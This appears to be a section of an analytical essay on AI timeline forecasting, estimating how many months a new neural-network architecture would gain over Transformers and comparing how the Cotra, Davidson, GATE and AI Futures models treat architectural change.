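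Organising hardware better can raise output even when the hardware totals don't change. Cerebras expects that combining its hardware with AMD's GPUs will produce up to five times as many tokens per megawatt. If the company's forecast is right, counting FLOP/s could miss a large difference in output.

In 2026, researchers proposed modelling each type of accelerator separately, with its own bottlenecks. For GPUs, they would track utilisation closely. For Groq's design, they would look at the cost and density of on-chip memory and the number of chips needed for a large model. For Cerebras, they would track how many wafers TSMC can connect and deliver. They also argue, less convincingly, that a FLOP on some chips does more work because those chips use a more complex basic operation. If a FLOP always means one arithmetic operation, such a chip is reusing data better, and the benefit should be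 counted as higher utilisation.

The method is at an early stage and needs measurements that companies often keep private. Its developers expect GPUs to remain dominant until about 2028, so simple totals may not cause large errors before then. Such errors are more likely in forecasts into the 2030s, because a new chip could go from design to large-scale production in that time.

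## What a change of architecture would do to timelines

A forecaster can convert a new architecture's net gain into months by calculating how long the Transformer would need to catch up through larger training runs alone. A tenfold net gain equals about 17 months if training compute grows fivefold a year, and more than three years if it doubles each year.

### From a net gain to months

Suppose a laboratory's training compute grows by a factor of G every year. After t years, a Transformer has G^t times as much effective compute as it has today. A new architecture multiplies today's effective compute by its net gain, g × r. The Transformer catches up when G^t = g × r, so t = ln(g × r) / ln(G) years. Converting to months and subtracting the time needed to prepare kernels or chips gives

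**months gained = 12 × ln(g × r) / ln(G) − delay**

The table shows the months gained with no delay.

| New architecture | Net gain (g × r) | G = 5 | G = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 10, r = 1 | 10 | 17 | 40 |
| g = 10, r = 1/8 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| g = 10, r = 1/20 | 0.5 | −5 | −12 |
| Olmo Hybrid | 1.5–2 | 3–5 | 7–12 |

Only the last row uses a measured gain. The negative values apply to a laboratory that switches architecture despite the problem. A laboratory that noticed the problem would keep its Transformer and lose only what it spent on the tests.

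The same discovery is worth more when compute grows slowly, but slow growth could also make discoveries rarer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses this equation for progress in algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of algorithms and E is the compute used for research experiments. β sets how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows in proportion to the logarithm of E. If growth in E fell from fivefold to twofold a year, algorithms that had been improving threefold a year would eventually improve only 1.6-fold a year. The equation leaves out researchers' labour, so it probably overstates the effect of slower compute growth if good ideas are scarcer than chips.

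Subtracting the whole time spent writing kernels is correct if the laboratory could get the result from the chips it has today. If the kernels for a tenfold gain take six months, the laboratory reaches in six months what it would have reached with the Transformer in 17, so it gains 11 months. For a more distant goal, the laboratory can keep the full 17-month gain, because compute keeps growing while engineers write the kernels.

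New chips usually take longer. If they take three years and G is 5, they arrive 19 months after Transformers pass the level that the new design could have reached today. If G is 2, the new design still reaches that level four months before Transformers do.

The right value of G also depends on what else improves. According to figures based on Epoch AI's data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, compute for leading models has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year and the efficiency of algorithms by 3.0, so effective compute has grown by about 10.7 a year. If the Transformer would keep benefiting from better data and training methods, G should be about 10.7, and a tenfold gain is worth about 12 months instead of 17.

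### When the conversion fails

The formula assumes that performance depends only on effective compute and that the gain is constant. If the gain grew with scale as fast as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, a 17-month lead would become a 23-month lead after another tenfold increase in compute. Two models with the same effective compute can also differ in specific abilities, such as recalling an exact detail from a long text.

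A more serious problem arises if the new architecture can do something that no Transformer could do with any amount of compute. The gain is then infinite by definition, and the formula can't give a date. Davidson and Houlden allow for a change of this kind in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They write that fitting 30 years of AI progress into one year would require either an efficiency improvement of about 30 orders of magnitude or a new paradigm that brings massive progress without much more effective compute. They think the new paradigm is more likely.

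### How forecasting models treat architecture

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She started from the compute that training it would take with the architectures available in 2020, as *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains. She then assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two to three and a half years, until it had fallen by two to five orders of magnitude.

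Algorithms therefore improve smoothly in her model, at a rate that doesn't depend on compute. She treats breakthroughs separately, as discoveries that make a practically impossible training run feasible. According to *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, her framework also allows some probability that no amount of compute would be enough with the ideas available in 2020.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy calculates effective compute by multiplying software quality, hardware efficiency and spending. In the model, research effort improves software continuously, with diminishing returns. Davidson assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling current methods, without a new algorithmic paradigm.

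Davidson measures the remaining distance in effective compute. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much as AI able to do a fifth of them. In a simple version without AI automation, effective compute grows tenfold every two years, so crossing that gap takes eight years. A net tenfold gain at the start would cut this to six. Davidson later adjusted the full model's results by hand, partly because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress. This lowered his 10th-percentile estimate of the time needed to cross the gap from 0.8 years to 0.3.

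Both models underestimated the pace of progress. Alexander reports that they expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, a third of the rate in Epoch AI's data. Most of the error was in the forecast for algorithms, the part Cotra said she had spent the least time on. Putting the newer figures into Davidson's model moved its median date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. Correcting the rate of ordinary progress thus shifted the forecast by 13 years, more than a sudden tenfold gain would at any growth rate in the table.

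The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had a different objection to Cotra's method, which was that he expected a paradigm shift to make the calculation irrelevant, just as engineers in 1920 could build an aeroplane that nobody could have built in 1900. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that most of his criticism concerns assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make. As of 2026, Alexander thinks no paradigm shift has happened yet. He considers the 2024 move to test-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers, too small to count. But Yudkowsky used the possibility of a shift to argue for shorter timelines. He thought that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, someone would probably find a better approach first.

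Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also sets the amount of compute needed for full automation, and models hardware and software progress as separate research processes. It limits how fast companies can add chips. A user could represent a new architecture by lowering the compute requirement or raising software efficiency, but would have to choose by how much.

AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published the *AI Futures Model* in 2025. The model multiplies training compute by software efficiency, which rises with research effort. Research effort depends on human and AI labour, compute for experiments, and how well researchers choose those experiments. In August 2026, the group updated the model to include the training runs that developers need before they can use a software improvement, which makes very fast progress less likely in the model. The group also said it increasingly doubts that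 a single number for training compute determines what an AI model can do.

| Model | How algorithms improve | Does progress depend on compute? | Can the architecture change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | At a steady exponential rate | No | Yes, as a separate chance of a breakthrough |
| Davidson | Smoothly, with research effort | Yes, through experiments and AI labour | Only as part of gradual progress |
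| *GATE* | Smoothly, with research investment | Yes, through experiments and AI labour | Only if the user changes the inputs |
| AI Futures Project | Smoothly, but faster as AI automates research | Yes, through experiments and AI labour | Only as part of gradual progress |

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Model's developers, has asked whether the model should include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of progress. How much this would matter depends on how near the forecast milestone is. His milestone is the "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its programmers than stop using it.

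In the August update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast. He expected the excess over normal speed to double every five months, and the milestone to arrive when the speed-up reached 20-fold. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone at about May 2028. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, a tenfold gain from a new architecture would bring that date forward by about 12 months, provided that developers had the architecture working within nine months. If they took 21 months or more, the gain would come too late to make any difference.

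The group's forecast dates have also moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group has since listed a November update whose title places the "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid AI self-improvement, in 2027. Earlier dates leave less time for a new architecture to affect them.

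### Whether needing a new idea means a long wait

In May 2026, Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI needn't be far away even if it requires a new paradigm. He was responding to people who accept that current models are improving but think the need for a new paradigm puts AGI far off. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. The Transformer was nine years old, so he expected an equally important successor in about nine years, with a 25 per cent chance of it arriving within three.

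To derive that figure, treat the present as a random moment between the last big idea and the next. Let u be the share of the interval that has already passed, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If T years have passed, the whole interval lasts T/u years. The next idea arrives within t years if u is at least T/(T + t), so the probability is

**P = t / (T + t)**

For the Transformer, T = 9, so the chance of a successor is 3/12, or 25 per cent, within three years and 50 per cent within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so T is 16 for an advance of that size, and the chance reaches 25 per cent after a little over five years. The same rule gives a 25 per cent chance that the Transformer's successor takes more than 27 years and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 81.

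The historical record is too short to test the rule. In 1976, nine years after Alexander's date for the multilayer perceptron, the rule would also have given a 25 per cent chance of a successor within three years, but the next milestone on his list came 34 years later. In 2013 it would have given even odds of a successor to deep learning within three years, and the Transformer arrived after four.

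The answer also depends on which milestones count. If test-time compute was the last new paradigm, T is two years and the chance of another reaches 25 per cent in eight months. If deep learning dates from the end of the 1980s, when researchers had most of the necessary methods, the chance of another advance of that size takes about 12 years to reach 25 per cent.

Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than Lindy's law implies, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI will soon help them. But he also says leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If so, most of the added researchers are improving Transformers, and their number is weak evidence of how soon someone will find a replacement.

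Alexander expects little delay between the discovery of a new architecture and its use. ChatGPT appeared five years after the Transformer, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, and laboratories now have large clusters ready. His expectation is reasonable for a design like Olmo Hybrid, which trains about as fast as a Transformer, but less convincing for one that needs new kernels or chips. Developers also spent part of those five years learning how to scale the Transformer well. By Alexander's rule, the chance of having a new architecture in use within five years is 36 per cent with no delay, 25 per cent if preparation takes two years and 18 per cent if it takes three.

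With T = 9, the rule gives a 10 per cent chance in the first year, which also suggests a starting value for the yearly chance that Kokotajlo asked about. Suppose, for illustration, that the discovery brings a tenfold net gain while compute grows fivefold a year. The expected logarithmic gain that year is 0.1 × ln(10), or 0.23, which would speed up average logarithmic growth by 14 per cent. A smooth model could match that average and still be badly wrong about any particular year, because most years would bring no gain from the discovery and one would bring the equivalent of 17 months of compute growth.

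Alexander also argues that forecasters can extrapolate current trends even if language models fail. He expects laboratories to spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress then to resume from the same point at the same rate. The move from LSTMs to Transformers doesn't support his expectation of an unchanged rate, because in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments the Transformer improved faster with added compute. A successor could also improve faster, or it could start well behind the best Transformers and need years of tuning.

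### Researchers who expect language models to be replaced

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, still holds that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). That month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* in the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

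LeCun and Marcus want different kinds of replacement for today's architecture. By Alexander's account, LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. A deep learning system could probably use much of the existing hardware and software, but a system that relied heavily on logical rules might not, because matrix units tend to be poorly suited to rules.

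People who think language models are the wrong route to AGI can still disagree about how long the right one will take. *A bear case*, a sceptical forecast posted on LessWrong in 2025, leaves open whether the missing piece is a slight change to the architecture or a completely new approach that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Two readers gave the overall forecast probabilities of about 60 and 70 per cent. If a slight change is enough, laboratories could adopt it on their existing clusters within months. AGI could then arrive soon even if the forecast is right about the limits of current models.

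Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about such limits, because deep learning has overcome one after another. The two he takes more seriously are that current models don't keep learning as they work and that they need far more data than people do. He thinks both problems might last, but he isn't sure AI has to solve either before it can automate AI research. If AI can automate research without solving them, he expects the automated researchers to find the new paradigms soon afterwards. The date of a new architecture would then depend on how quickly Transformers improve.

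Byrnes, who expects a very different learning algorithm, concedes in *Foom and doom 1* that highly profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The rarity of such breakthroughs is some reason to doubt a sudden leap from an unknown design, but it has less bearing on gradual change of the kind that produced hybrids.

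### Advantages that small tests miss

A laboratory can reject a better architecture that is already available. Researchers try most ideas in small models and run larger tests only if the first results look good. A design whose advantage grows with scale may therefore be dropped before anyone tests it in a large model.

Suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as a Transformer in a test of 10¹⁸ FLOP. If its relative gain grows as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, it multiplies by about 2.1 with each tenfold increase in compute:

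| Size of training run (FLOP) | Gain over the Transformer |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.5 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.2 |
| 10²² | 10 |
| 10²⁴ | 43 |

A team that tested only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would discard a design that could save more than 97 per cent of the compute in a large run. These numbers are illustrative, and no known rival to the Transformer has shown such a pattern.

A larger test of this one design, using 10²⁰ FLOP, would cost about $140. It would take about 70 hours on an H100 at 40 per cent utilisation, at $2 an hour. Testing 1,000 designs this way, with eight learning rates each, would cost about $1.1 million if they all ran as fast as a Transformer, or $22 million if poor kernels held them to a twentieth of that speed. A large laboratory could afford either, but a university group could not.

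Some advantages of a new architecture might appear only in runs much larger than a laboratory's routine tests. If a design starts to outperform existing ones at 100 times the current size of those tests, and the tests grow fivefold a year, the laboratory will notice after about 34 months. If the tests only double each year, it will take about 80 months. Slower growth in compute makes a new architecture more valuable but also delays its discovery, unless someone pays for an unusually large test.

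Training each candidate at several sizes can shorten the wait, because it shows how fast the design improves with scale as well as how good it is now. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts an LSTM's reducible loss by 27 per cent and a Transformer's by 35 per cent. Researchers could see that difference well before the curves crossed, but they would still have to tune both designs fairly and assume that the exponents hold at larger scales.

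Small tests can also make a design look better than it is, as MiniMax found with its hybrid. Such a result gives managers reason to demand more evidence before the next switch. It also makes Alexander's prediction of a few months of confusion look optimistic, because laboratories that returned to their rejected designs would have to repeat many of the tests on large models.

The leading companies keep their newest architectures secret, so outside forecasters can only look for a jump in performance and may not notice a switch even after it happens. AI Futures Project assumes that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, currently by 15 points a year. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, a tenfold gain would add about 15 points at once, which would be easy to notice. A gain like Olmo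 Hybrid's would add three or four points, about as much as two to four months of ordinary progress.
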